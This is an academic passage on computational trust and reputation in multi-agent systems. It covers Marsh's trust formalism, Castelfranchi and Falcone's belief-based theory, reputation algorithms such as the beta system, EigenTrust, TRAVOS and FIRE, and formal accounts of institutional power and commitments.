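Later experiments put 21 agents on the grid. When all moved at random and six also chose at random whether to cooperate, those six took four of the five highest scores. Marsh then let trusting agents tend to move towards others they trusted. Without random cooperators, stable groups formed and the average score was 277. The highest score, 468, went to an agent at the centre of a group that had never defected. With six random cooperators, the average was 187, and those six took three of the five highest scores by wandering into groups and defecting. Moving towards agents they trusted therefore helped trusting agents to cooperate, but it did not protect them from exploitation. Marsh expected agents to do better if they could warn one another.

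These results are weak evidence that trust improves decisions. Marsh reported a typical run of each experiment rather than averages over many runs, and an agent's score depended partly on how often it happened to meet others. In another experiment, low-scoring agents adopted the strategies of high-scoring ones, and the number of random cooperators fell from six to one. But the random cooperators also moved at random, so they may have failed because of their movement rather than their choices in the game. Every agent in the PlayGround is also able to cooperate, so the experiments test judgements about willingness but not about competence.

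### The faults that Marsh admitted

Marsh presented his formalism as a starting point and listed many of its faults, several of which come from the arithmetic. For example, multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so when A distrusts an agent and the outcome would harm A, A's situational trust is positive. Marsh suggested that A could be trusting the agent not to carry out the harmful task, but the same positive value can also mean that A expects help with a task it wants done.

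The threshold formula fails more seriously when distrust outweighs competence. Suppose A's trust in some agent is −0.8 and it rates the agent's competence at 0.3, with the same utility, importance and risk as before. Situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.32. The threshold is 0.4 / (0.3 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.40. Since −0.32 is above −0.40, by the formula A should rely on an incompetent agent that it strongly distrusts. Marsh called such behaviour nonsensical and thought he might have to take trust back out of the threshold formula.

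Experiments in the PlayGround revealed two further problems. Agents changed their trust by percentages, so an agent with a negative value could never earn positive trust. Marsh tried fixed steps of 0.05 instead in a final experiment. The agents also calculated utility directly from the payoffs, which pushed one value of situational trust to 3.71, although the formalism requires it to stay below 1.

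An agent that knows the rules can exploit them too, by behaving well until its partner's trust is high and then cheating when it has the most to gain. Marsh saw no complete defence against this, but a sharp loss of trust after a betrayal would stop a trickster from deceiving the same agent twice, and the victim could warn others.

### Trust as a structure of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, objected that a degree of trust is arbitrary unless one first explains what trust consists of. In their account, A can trust B only if A has a goal, because A trusts B to do something that A wants. This trust is made up of beliefs about B and the task:

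| Belief | What A believes in the example |
|---|---|
| Competence | B can run the analysis well enough |
| Disposition | B will actually run it |
| Dependence | A needs B, or at least does better by relying on it |
| Fulfilment | A will get its analysis, thanks to B |
| Willingness | B has decided to run it |
| Persistence | B will not change its mind partway |
| Self-confidence | B knows that it can run it |

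A's trust in B itself rests mainly on the beliefs that B is competent and that B is disposed to do the task. When B has intentions of its own, disposition means that B is willing and will persist. A also needs a belief about circumstances, such as whether the computing slot will be free. Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust in the partner's qualities internal and trust in the circumstances external. More of one can make up for less of the other, so A can accept a less capable partner if the software is reliable and somebody checks the results.

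This account applies to more situations than the prisoner's dilemma. Deutsch had limited trust to cases where a person could lose more from misplaced trust than gain from justified trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone considered this limit arbitrary. They also rejected the idea that trust always gives the other party a selfish reason to cheat. Two co-authors who both want a report finished have no such reason, but each still relies on the other to write part of it.

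### From beliefs to delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as the mental counterpart of delegation, in which A leaves part of its own plan to B. To decide whether to delegate, A first calculates a degree of trust from how certain it is of each belief:

Degree of trust = certainty about opportunity × certainty about ability × certainty that B will act

The last term is the product of A's certainty that B intends to act and A's certainty that B will persist. Suppose A is 0.9 certain that the slot will be free, 0.8 certain that B can run the analysis, 0.9 certain that B intends to run it, and 0.9 certain that B will persist. The degree of trust is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58.

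Multiplying the terms assumes that they are independent, which they often are not. An agent that doubts its own ability may be reluctant to start, and Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that a capable agent can create opportunities. If A is 0.8 certain that B is able and 0.75 certain that B is willing, the product is 0.60. But if B would agree only to jobs it can do, being willing implies being able, so A should be 0.75 certain that B is both.

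A high degree of trust is not enough for A to delegate, because A also has to accept the remaining risk. A may refuse some risks, however unlikely the loss or large the gain. It might never hand over its only copy of the data, for instance. Castelfranchi and Falcone represent this as a limit on acceptable damage, which A applies separately from the degree of trust.

Delegation can go wrong because A trusts B too much or too little. If A is overconfident, it might let B choose the statistical method when B doesn't know enough to choose well, or fail to check the results. An overcautious A might turn down good partners, or prescribe every step and so lose the benefit of B's expertise. A also has to decide how long to investigate B before delegating. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise stopping when more evidence would help the decision too little to justify gathering it.

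### Two partners with the same chance of success

Suppose A can choose between B and C. B wants to help because it needs A's editing, but has little experience with the software. C is an expert but has no reason to help A, and might not start or might give up when it gets busy with its own work. The slot is certain to be free.

| | Ability | Intention | Persistence | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
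| B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A trusts both to the same degree but should take different precautions with each. A should give B instructions, test it on data with known answers, and check its final figures, since B may return a wrong analysis without realising it. A should offer C a reward or agree on a penalty, and ask early on whether C has started the work.

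If instructions raised B's ability to 0.90, A's degree of trust in B would rise to 0.90, but the same instructions would not help C, which already knows how to run the analysis. If a reward raised C's intention to 1.00 and its persistence to 0.90, A's degree of trust in C would be 0.90. The reward would not help B, which is already trying as hard as it can. If the slot itself were uncertain, neither measure would help, and A should reserve the slot.

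Marsh's formulas capture part of this difference, because perceived competence is a separate term in the threshold. But A's record of dealings with a partner goes into a single estimate of general trust, so the estimate could fall in the same way whether the partner changed its mind or the computer broke down.

### The dispute over probability

Gambetta had defined trust in terms of probability. We trust someone, in his sense, when we think they are likely enough to benefit us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. Williamson (1993) argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* that the word "trust", used this way, adds nothing to the idea of risk. He held that people in business who weigh the chances and safeguards of a deal are calculating, and he called "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms. He reserved the word "trust" for very close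 relationships, such as those between family, friends and lovers.

Castelfranchi and Falcone agreed with Williamson that if trust were only a subjective probability, the term would be redundant. But they argued that trust is more than that, and that a probability alone leaves out where the estimate comes from and how to change it. In their example, a father worries whether his daughter is safe with a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than for a probability, and does not care about the colour of the boy's car. A theory of trust should explain why some information matters and some does not.

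This argument succeeds against treating trust as only a number. In the case of B and C, A cannot tell from 0.60 whether to offer instructions or a reward. The argument is less effective against Gambetta's definition, because someone who defines trust as a probability can still base the estimate on separate judgements of ability, willingness and opportunity. Castelfranchi and Falcone's own formula does this when it multiplies degrees of certainty into one figure. They show that the separate judgements are necessary, but not that probability is the wrong way to express them. Their emphasis on each agent's own attitude to risk is also consistent with Gambetta, who expected the threshold to vary from person to person.

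They also claimed that agents may decide differently even when the overall probability of success is the same. One agent might give a difficult task to a reliable partner but refuse to give an easy one to an unreliable partner. This is only a difference in temperament if failure would do equal harm in both cases, but the harm often differs. An incompetent partner may return a bad analysis, while a hostile one may also sell the data. Ordinary decision theory can include these different losses, provided that the agent distinguishes between the two kinds of partner.

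Castelfranchi and Falcone argued against Williamson that economics can explain only influences that change a person's rewards, and so cannot account for training or self-confidence. This underestimates economics, which has long distinguished uncertainty about a partner's quality from uncertainty about the partner's effort. An economist could adopt Castelfranchi and Falcone's whole list of beliefs without using the word "trust", so Williamson's objection to the word partly holds.

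Castelfranchi and Falcone's better reply was that whether a description is sufficient depends on its purpose. A needs only the probability of failure and the size of the loss to insure itself against a failed analysis, but to prevent the failure it needs to know the likely cause, which an overall estimate of risk does not contain. They are right about this, whatever one calls the beliefs involved.

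In 2000 they supported their case with examples and argument rather than experiments. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues later formalized the theory in logic, and agreed that reducing trust to a number loses important properties. In *From Manifesta to Krypta* (2011), Falcone, Piunti and colleagues simulated agents delegating tasks to partners they might not know, and reported that being able to judge others by category was relevant in open systems.

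### Motives that others can identify and that last

The belief-based theory assumes that B has beliefs and motives and that A can work out what they are, which is hard to do from results alone. If no analysis arrives, A cannot tell whether B was unable to run it, decided not to, or found the slot occupied. A needs other evidence, such as an earlier observation of B attempting a similar job or a credible explanation from B. Castelfranchi and Falcone also mention reasoning, stereotypes and reputation as sources. Marsh's agents don't need a theory of B's mind, but they have to recognise which past situations resemble the present one.

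Both accounts also work only if B's abilities and motives last from one task to the next. If B's owner replaces its program, A's average of 0.6 and A's beliefs about B's competence describe the old program. A can foresee some changes if it knows B's motive. B helps A because it needs a paper edited, so B may stop helping once the paper is finished. If A only averages past dealings, it will go on trusting B until B fails to help.

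## Reputation computed from past dealings, 2000 to 2008

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, agent A judges agent B based on beliefs about B's ability and motives. A buyer on an online market rarely has such beliefs about a seller. Zacharia and Maes (2000) pointed out in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms* that members of electronic communities are often unrelated and may never have met. But the market does keep records of past sales, so researchers used these records to calculate reputation, an estimate of an agent's reliability based on others' reports.

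### Strangers on markets and file-sharing networks

Jøsang and Ismail (2002) argued in *The Beta Reputation System* that lawsuits give online buyers limited protection against cheating, because it is often unclear which courts have jurisdiction and going to court may cost more than the contract is worth. A public record of past conduct is a partial substitute. It helps buyers choose a seller and gives sellers a reason to be honest, because cheating now will lose them customers later. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, distinguish this use of reputation in markets from its use within groups, where it helps to uphold norms.

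On the auction site eBay, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and a user's reputation was the sum of these ratings over six months. A sum favours busy sellers, so a seller with 100 good ratings and 20 bad ones scores 80, ahead of one with 70 good ratings and no bad ones. The ratings were also doubtful. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a finding by Paul Resnick and others that eBay ratings were almost always positive, and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated. This suggests that users returned favours and retaliated for complaints.

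Peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers send files directly to one another, had no company to collect ratings. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) described malicious peers that answered virtually any request with a decoy file. They thought it better to identify the bad peers than the bad files, because an attacker can produce an almost unlimited number of decoys.

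### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail wanted a score with a basis in statistics. Suppose B does each job well with some fixed probability *p*, which A does not know. Before A has any evidence, it treats all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A good outcome is more probable when *p* is high, so after each one A multiplies the weight it gives to every value of *p* by *p* itself. After a bad outcome it multiplies by 1 − *p*. Once B has *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the weight of each value is proportional to:

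*p*ʳ × (1 − *p*)ˢ

Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution. Its average is the score:

Score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The result is the same as if every agent began with one good outcome and one bad one, so a stranger scores 0.5. The standard deviation, which measures how uncertain A still is about *p*, is the square root of [score × (1 − score) / (*r* + *s* + 3)].

Suppose B has done eight analyses well and two badly, while C has done two well and none badly.

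| | Good | Bad | Share of good outcomes | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

If A is choosing now for a single job, B and C are equally good choices, because the score is already A's probability that the job will go well. But A knows much less about C than about B. One more failure would lower B's score to 0.69 and C's to 0.60. A therefore has more to learn from asking others about C, or from giving C a small trial job. Jøsang and Ismail's published rating, which rescales the score to run from −1 to 1, does not show this difference, since both agents get 0.5.

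The system can also record partly good outcomes. A user who is half satisfied adds 0.5 to each count. To combine reports from several users, the system adds their counts, which is correct only if no outcome appears in more than one report.

### Forgetting old outcomes

B's ten outcomes count equally in this calculation, although its program may have changed since the first. Jøsang and Ismail introduced a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Each time a new report arrives, the system multiplies the old counts by the factor and then adds the report. All reports count equally if the factor is 1, and only the latest counts if it is 0.

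With a factor of 0.9, B's score depends on the order of its outcomes. It is 0.79 if the two failures came first and 0.66 if they came last. In the second case, A should prefer C, whose score is 0.74.

Jøsang and Ismail also considered an agent that receives 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its final score is 0.50, the same as for an agent A knows nothing about. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score is 0.14. But forgetting also limits how sure A can become of anyone. At 0.9, the counts cannot add up to more than 10, so even an agent that never fails cannot score above 0.92. A low factor suits partners that change quickly and a high one suits steady partners, but A has to choose the factor before it knows which kind B is.

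### EigenTrust and the rater's own score

Counting every report equally lets a dishonest rater influence the result as much as an honest one. Jøsang and Ismail proposed to discount each report according to the rater's own reputation. If a rater D has *R* good outcomes and *S* bad ones, and reports *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones for C, the good outcomes count as:

2*Rr* / ((*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*)

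If D has the same record as B, eight good outcomes and two bad, D's report of eight good outcomes and no bad ones counts as only 2.3 good outcomes. A report from a rater with no record is given no weight.

But D's reputation depends on its raters, whose reputations depend on theirs. EigenTrust calculates all of these scores together:

1. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, and replaces negative results with 0.
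2. It divides these figures by their total, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to 1. A malicious peer therefore cannot give its friends unlimited trust.
3. It asks the peers it trusts for their figures, and weights each answer by its trust in the peer that gave it.
4. It extends this to friends of friends, and so on, until the scores stop changing.

Every peer arrives at the same list of scores, the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. The scores are only relative. A peer's trust value of 0 for another may mean that the two have never met or that the other has sent it bad files. Marsh had distinguished these two cases.

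The steps so far have a serious weakness. Suppose P and X are honest, and M and N are malicious and give all their trust to each other. P gives all its trust to X. X gives 0.9 to P and 0.1 to M, because M once sent it a good file. In each round some trust passes from X to M and none comes back, so M and N end up with all the trust in the network.

Kamvar and colleagues solved this by choosing a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and giving them a fixed share of trust in every round. If P is pre-trusted and the share is 0.2, M and N end with a combined trust of only 0.15. The remedy depends on choosing the pre-trusted peers well, because one that joined the conspirators would pass its trust to them.

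In the main EigenTrust simulations, 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, shared a network with varying numbers of malicious peers. When malicious peers made up 40% of the network, always sent fake files and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose sources at random, compared with about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Good peers also sent fake files by mistake 5% of the time, so choosing better sources could not have eliminated all fake downloads.

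### TRAVOS and the witness's record

Kamvar and colleagues assumed that peers who are honest about their files are also likely to be honest in their reports. But D might run excellent analyses and still lie about a competitor, so Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, had each agent keep a separate record of how well every witness's reports had matched later events.

An agent using TRAVOS first computes a beta score from its own dealings with a partner. It then calculates its confidence, the probability that the partner's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of that score. With a margin of 0.2, A's confidence is 0.92 for B and 0.69 for C. If A requires a confidence of at least 0.9, it relies on its own experience of B but asks witnesses about C.

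Suppose D reports that C has done eight jobs well and two badly, which gives C a score of 0.75. A checks this report in three steps.

1. **Find similar reports.** TRAVOS divides scores into ranges, for example five of equal width. A looks up earlier occasions when D gave some agent a score between 0.6 and 0.8 and A then dealt with that agent. Suppose there were ten, and seven of those dealings went well.
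2. **Estimate D's accuracy.** A calculates a beta distribution from the seven successes and three failures. The part of it between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.54, so A puts the accuracy of D's report at 0.54.
3. **Shrink the report.** A moves the average and standard deviation of D's report towards those of a total stranger, keeping 54% of the distance. D's ten outcomes now count as about 2.1 good and 0.8 bad.

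If only one of the ten dealings had gone well, the accuracy would be below 0.001 and the report would have almost no effect. A witness with no history gets 0.2, so TRAVOS initially gives its reports little weight. When a report is wrong, A does not need to know whether D lied or C really worked harder for D than it does for A.

Teacy and colleagues tested this on 101 simulated providers, whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer with no experience of the providers had to estimate their reliability from the reports of 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported their true experience, noisy ones added random errors, and liars reversed their scores, so that 0.9 became 0.1. They compared the method with an extended beta system that ignores reports far from the majority view, and averaged each result over 50 runs.

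When half or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS made errors no larger than the beta system's, and its errors shrank as the consumer gained experience of the witnesses. The beta system did not improve, because it does not learn which witnesses are unreliable. Both systems did better than a consumer that guessed 0.5 for everyone when half the witnesses lied, but worse when all of them did, though TRAVOS's errors were then smaller than the beta system's. The beta system had a small advantage when all the witnesses were noisy and the consumer had dealt with each fewer than ten times. Random errors tend to cancel out, so the majority view was a good guide in that case.

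TRAVOS therefore needs a history with each witness before it is very useful. In another test, half the witnesses lied and the consumer had only ten past dealings with each. Adding the witnesses' reports to the consumer's own experience temporarily made its estimates worse. This did not happen with 20 past dealings per witness.

### ReGreT, FIRE and other kinds of evidence

A may have no dealings with C and know no witnesses either. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* added social information for such cases. An agent keeps its own ratings, giving recent ones more weight, and uses a network of social relations to decide which witnesses to consult and how far to believe them. It can also judge C by the reputation of the agents C is connected to, or by C's role, such as buyer or seller. The model arranges the rated qualities in a hierarchy, so a general reputation can draw on several narrower ones.

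Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, objected that ReGreT does not explain how an agent obtains its map of social relations. Without the map, little more than direct experience remains. Their own model, FIRE, combines four sources:

- **Direct experience.** A's ratings of C lose weight with age. In the experiments a rating five rounds old counts half as much as a new one.
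- **Role-based rules.** A's owner can supply rules such as "expect complete honesty from agents with the same owner", each with a strength.
- **Witnesses.** A asks the acquaintances most likely to know C. Those that cannot answer refer A to others, up to a fixed number of steps.
- **Certified references.** C keeps signed ratings from its past partners and shows them to A, as a job applicant would.

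FIRE takes a weighted average of the four results. Each result's weight depends on how much A's owner values the source, how many ratings the source provides, and how well those ratings agree. The owner's setting defaults to 2 for direct experience and for rules, 1 for witnesses, and 0.5 for references. References get the lowest default because C will show only its best ones, but they are quick to obtain and available even to an agent that has just arrived.

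Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with SPORAS, a central system that updates one public score for each provider. Of the 100 providers, 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Five hundred consumers used each method and gained between −10 and 10 from each dealing. A second experiment compared consumers with and without references. The table shows the average gain.

| Dealing | SPORAS | FIRE | Own experience and witnesses | The same plus references |
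|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.20 | −0.16 | −0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3rd | 1.80 | 2.30 | −0.35 | 2.94 |
| 5th | 3.53 | 5.06 | 0.40 | 5.02 |
| 10th | 3.62 | 5.53 | 2.57 | 5.89 |

FIRE overtook SPORAS by the second dealing, although it used far fewer ratings. After ten rounds it used an average of 3.28 ratings per evaluation, compared with 15.55 for SPORAS. Service in this simulation got worse with distance from the provider, so a distant consumer's rating could mislead a consumer nearby. SPORAS treated all ratings alike, while FIRE gave most weight to the consumer's own ratings.

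References had a large effect, but the experiment favoured them because Huynh and colleagues assumed that all agents exchange ratings honestly. Under that assumption, no provider could get a friend to sign a false reference. The signature proves who wrote a reference and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not prove that the reference is true.

### The ART competitions

Each team had tested its model in its own simulation, which made the results hard to compare. The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed gave teams a common game, with international competitions from 2006 to 2008. Each agent ran an art-appraisal business and knew some periods of painting better than others. It could buy opinions on a painting from its rivals, and reports on how reliable other rivals were. The sellers could lie in both. Accurate appraisals attracted more clients, and the agent that earned the most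 won.

A team from the University of Southampton, where researchers had developed TRAVOS and FIRE, won in 2006. Successful agents relied mainly on comparing the opinions they bought with the paintings' true values, and made little use of reports about third parties. With few competitors and many rounds, an agent could soon test every rival for itself. The competitions are therefore good evidence that direct experience can be enough in a small, stable group, but they were a weak test of reputation in large open systems, where an agent may deal with most partners only once.

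### New identities

An agent with a bad record can leave and come back under a new name. In the beta system, two good outcomes and eight bad ones give a score of 0.25, while a newcomer gets 0.5, so an agent with that record doubles its score by starting again. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that a separate system verifies identities and that no agent can change its own, rather than trying to solve this problem themselves.

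SPORAS starts newcomers at the lowest possible score and never lets anyone fall below it. A cheat then gains nothing from a new name, but an honest newcomer looks just like a cheat and may find no customers. EigenTrust also starts newcomers at 0, but gives them a chance by directing 10% of downloads to peers with that score. An attacker can exploit this by creating thousands of identities, which is called a Sybil attack. The fake peers fill the pool of newcomers, send bad files and disappear, while honest newcomers almost never get chosen.

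Kamvar and colleagues proposed making each new identity harder to create, for example by requiring the user to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot. Such a puzzle deters mass registration only while computers cannot solve it, and it does not stop someone who needs just one new name for a profitable fraud. Tying reputation to a lasting owner is a stronger remedy, and designers of identity schemes for language-model agents have returned to it, including Liu (2026) in *The Civilization Framework*.

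### Collusion among raters

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The sale failed only because the buyer became suspicious.

Pre-trusted peers protect EigenTrust well against a closed ring of this kind, but less well against spies. In one attack that Kamvar and colleagues simulated, the spies sent only good files and gave all the trust they earned to malicious partners that sent fakes. By sending about 500 good files, the attackers got around 5,000 fakes downloaded, twice as many as when each malicious peer mixed good files with fakes. EigenTrust still did better than choosing peers at random. The simulations assumed that the network calculated its scores correctly. In practice, several peers calculate each score and take a majority vote, so if more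 than 40% of the network conspired, they could change the results.

Ignoring reports that differ from the majority fails when most of the reports come from conspirators. This can easily happen when the agent being rated has had few customers, since its friends may be the only ones with anything to report. TRAVOS can still discount their reports, but only if A has found their earlier reports to be false.

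Another approach is to make lying expensive. Huynh and colleagues describe a scheme by Jurca and Faltings in which agents buy and sell reports, and those that report falsely gradually lose money. The scheme covers reports that a partner either cooperated or cheated, and the guarantee that false reporters lose money may not hold for finer ratings.

### Good conduct before a large fraud

An agent can also build a good reputation through honest work and then exploit it by cheating on a valuable job. Suppose B completes 50 jobs worth 1 unit each, which gives it a score of 0.98, and then deliberately fails on a job worth 100. If every job counts equally, its score falls only to 0.96.

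Jøsang and Ismail suggested weighting each report by the value of the transaction. B's score would drop to 0.34, and B would find it hard to repeat the fraud under the same name. But B's score just before the large job was 0.98 with or without weighting, so weighting would not protect the first victim. A forgetting factor has the same limit, because it reacts only after a failure.

Keeping separate records for different kinds of job is more useful. Teacy and colleagues recommended this because an agent may behave differently when its obligations differ. If A counts only large jobs, B has no record and scores 0.5, so A can see before it commits itself that B is untested on large jobs. But each separate record contains less evidence, and for rare, valuable jobs there may be none.

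Cheating only some of the time is harder to detect. In EigenTrust's simulations, 20 malicious peers among 73 did the most damage when they sent good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that EigenTrust does not address peers that send a virus once in every 100 files. Such a peer would have a beta score of 0.98. A score measures how often a partner fails, so when a single failure could be disastrous, A also needs the limit on acceptable damage that Castelfranchi and Falcone proposed.

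### Lasting identities, steady behaviour and independent raters

All these models work only if an agent keeps the same identity long enough to build up a record and the same party controls that identity throughout. If B's owner sells its account, the buyer gets B's record of eight good outcomes.

They also assume that behaviour changes slowly compared with the rate at which reports arrive, and TRAVOS assumes that behaviour does not change at all. FIRE coped with moderate change. When each provider had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type, consumers using FIRE still made a clear gain, while those using SPORAS did noticeably worse. No average of past dealings would reliably predict the behaviour of a provider that switches after every few dealings.

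Raters must also be able to judge the outcome. A user can usually tell whether a song plays, but A may not notice that B used the wrong statistical test. A would then record a good outcome, and B's score would rise despite the mistake. Raters also need similar standards, or they will rate the same result differently.

Finally, the raters' errors must be independent. Suppose three witnesses each report eight good outcomes and two bad ones for B, but all are reporting the same ten outcomes. A adds them up to 24 good and 6 bad. Compared with a single report, the score rises only from 0.75 to 0.78, but the standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.07, so A becomes much more certain without learning anything new. Witnesses that share a source, an owner or the same faulty method of checking results would mislead A in the same way, even if they were honest.

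## Institutions, roles and the power they confer, 1996 to 2013

A reputation score can help agent A avoid a bad partner, but it does not determine who may reserve the computing slot for a whole group, or what B owes A once they have made a deal. People settle these questions through institutions such as courts, markets and committees, whose rules give official consequences to certain acts. From the mid-1990s, researchers built software versions of these institutions for open systems, where outsiders cannot inspect an agent's program.

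### Acts that count because of a role

Suppose A, B and C share a computer and appoint B to book its daily slot. When B sends the message "reserve Tuesday for A", A may use the slot on Tuesday and the others must leave it free. The message has this effect only because of the group's rules. B therefore has institutional power, which is the ability that rules give a role to create obligations or permissions by performing a recognised act. B also has power over A because A needs an analysis, but that power would exist without any rules.

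Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave a logical account of this power in 1996, in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*. Its central formula is:

X ⇒ₛ Y

This means that X counts as Y under the rules of institution *s*. In the example, X is "B sends the message while it is the booker", Y is "the slot is reserved", and *s* is the group. The formula has to name the institution because the same act can count as different things in different institutions. For example, raising a hand is a bid at an auction but a request to speak in a classroom.

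*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, distinguishes what an act causes from what it counts as, and makes the latter depend on the agent's role. The message adds a line to the computer's log whoever sends it, but it counts as reserving the slot only if the sender is the booker. If C replaces B as booker, C gains the power to reserve the slot and B loses it, although neither program has changed.

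### Able, permitted and empowered

Jones and Sergot illustrated the difference between power and permission with the logician David Makinson's example of a priest. A church forbids its priests to marry a couple of different religions unless both promise to raise their children in its faith. If a priest marries them without the promise, the church may punish him, but the marriage is valid. A priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power to marry them.

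The same distinctions apply to the computing slot:

| Case | Able | Empowered | Permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B reserves the slot for A | Yes | Yes | Yes | A has the slot |
| B reserves it for itself three days running, against the group's rules | Yes | Yes | No | B has the slot but faces a penalty |
| A sends the reservation message itself, as a suggestion | Yes | No | Yes | No reservation and no penalty |
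| B's network connection fails | No | Yes | Yes | No message and no reservation |

If only permitted reservations were valid, C would have to check whether B had broken a rule before relying on any reservation. Separating power from permission lets the others rely on the official act and deal with B's misconduct later.

A designer can still choose to make an unwanted act void instead of valid but forbidden. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, show both options for merchants who send price quotes to consumers. Under one set of rules, every quote is valid, but a merchant that has sent a consumer ten unsolicited quotes is forbidden to send another. If it sends one anyway, the consumer can accept it, and the merchant may be fined. Under the other set, only quotes the consumer asked for are valid. A merchant is allowed to send a few unsolicited quotes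 as advertising, but nobody can turn them into a contract.

### Commitments and their life cycle

An institution also needs a record of what its members owe each other. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, represented each obligation as a commitment C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* owes it to the creditor *y* to bring about the condition *p*, under the rules of a group *G* that also settles disputes.

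Singh listed six operations on commitments. B creates a commitment when it promises A the analysis, and discharges it by delivering. B can cancel the commitment if the group's rules allow it, and A or the group can release B from it. Delegation makes another agent, such as C, the debtor in B's place, and assignment makes another agent the creditor in A's place. B can create or cancel a commitment by sending the right message, but it cannot normally discharge one by saying it has done so.

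Later work added a condition that triggers the debt. In the notation of Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, B's promise to run the analysis in return for editing is C(B, A, paper edited, analysis delivered). It can be in the following states:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Conditional | B has made the promise, but A has not edited the paper |
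| Detached | A has edited the paper, so B now owes the analysis |
| Satisfied | B has delivered the analysis |
| Expired | A's time for editing ran out |
| Terminated | B cancelled before A edited the paper, or A released B |
| Violated | B cancelled after A had edited the paper |

This links two jobs, which the Contract Net had no way to do. But A still has to edit first and trust B to follow. If A also promises to edit once B has delivered, both commitments stay conditional until one agent acts first. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that sellers who will not ship before payment ask for a deposit first and the balance on delivery. A and B could similarly exchange half the editing for preliminary figures.

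Under the 2013 rules, a detached commitment becomes violated only when it is cancelled, so if B neither cancels nor delivers, it never counts as having broken its promise. Artikis and Sergot avoid this problem by attaching a deadline to each obligation.

### Why outsiders can check a commitment

Singh pointed out in a later retrospective that artificial intelligence researchers had long used "commitment" to mean a single agent's attachment to its own plan or belief. The "blindly committed" agents of the belief-desire-intention model are an example. An outsider cannot verify this kind of commitment, because B's program may contain nothing that corresponds to an intention, and if it does, B's owner can keep it private. But an outsider with access to the messages can see whether B made the promise, whether the edited paper arrived, and whether B sent the analysis.

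Singh therefore required that the state of the world, not any agent's opinion, determine whether a debtor has discharged a commitment. He noted that a promise to make the sky green differs from a promise to make it look green to the creditor. A and B face the same choice of wording. If B owes "an analysis that A accepts", A can keep B in debt by withholding acceptance, but B can discharge a debt of "an analysis" with a poor one.

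If a standard is based on commitments, a record of public events is enough to check whether an agent complies. The agent languages of the 1990s instead defined proper use of a message partly by what the sender believed and intended, so no test could establish whether another company's agent complied.

The two parties may still have different records. If B cancels just as A sends the edited paper, B's record shows the cancellation first and the commitment terminated, while A's record shows the editing first and the commitment violated by B. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) proposed message patterns and mild restrictions on agents' behaviour that keep the parties in agreement even when messages cross.

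Artikis and Sergot doubted that commitments alone could define a protocol for an open system. A rule that an acceptance commits a buyer to pay depends on a prior rule about who has the power to accept, and when. Singh's list specifies who may perform some operations, such as release by the creditor or the group, but it has no general account of how an agent gains or loses such a power. The two approaches are easy to combine, since exercising a power can create a commitment.

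### Electronic institutions and AMELI

In Barcelona, Marc Esteva, Carles Sierra and others developed electronic institutions, in which software controls every message between agents. A designer draws the institution in a graphical editor called ISLANDER. A second program, which Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) presented in *AMELI*, reads the resulting file and runs the institution. The agents can use any programming language, as long as they can open a communication channel.

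Each outside agent communicates only with its own governor, a program within AMELI that relays the agent's messages. The activities take place in scenes, which are conversations with fixed rules. The example is a market that runs double auctions, in which both buyers and sellers make offers.

1. **Admission.** An institution manager authorises the agent to enter and records which roles it may play.
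2. **Movement between scenes.** The trader goes to a meeting room, where a trade manager looks for others interested in the same goods. When there are enough, they move to a trade room and each becomes a buyer or a seller. An agent can take only the routes open to its role.
3. **Control of messages.** Each scene has a diagram of its possible states, and each arrow in it stands for a message that a certain role may send next. The governor passes its agent's message to a scene manager, which compares it with the diagram. A valid message reaches its addressees and moves the scene to its next state. An invalid one goes no further, and the governor informs the agent that it failed.
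4. **Obligations.** Some messages oblige the sender to send another later. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records that it must pay, and deletes the entry after the payment.

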